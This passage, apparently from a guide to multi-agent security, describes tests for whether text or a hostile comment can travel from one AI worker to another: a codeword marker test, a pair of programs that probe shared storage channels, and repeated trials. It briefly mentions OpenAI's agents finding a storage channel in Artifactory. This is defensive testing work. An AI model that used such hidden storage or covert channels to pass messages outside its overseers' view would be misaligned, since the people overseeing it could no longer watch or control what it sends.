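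The marker contains no instruction, so the test can show only whether text travels between workers. If the codeword reaches worker 5, a hostile comment might reach it too, but worker 5 might not follow any instructions in it. If the codeword doesn't arrive, worker 3 may have left it out of the summary.

A second test uses two small programs, so the result doesn't depend on what the model copies. One program, in worker 3's environment, writes a codeword everywhere it has permission to write, and the other, in worker 5's environment, searches everything it can read for it. This finds storage channels that ordinary runs may never use, including the kind OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory. It won't find covert channels, and it has to run on a copy of the system because writing everywhere can damage shared files.

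Both tests need repeating. *From Spark to Fire* ran 20 trials for each layout. Even a channel that carries the marker to worker 5 in 14% of runs could fail to carry it in all 20 independent runs about one time in 20. The team should run the tests again whenever it adds a tool, a shared service or another worker, since any of these can add an arrow to the graph.
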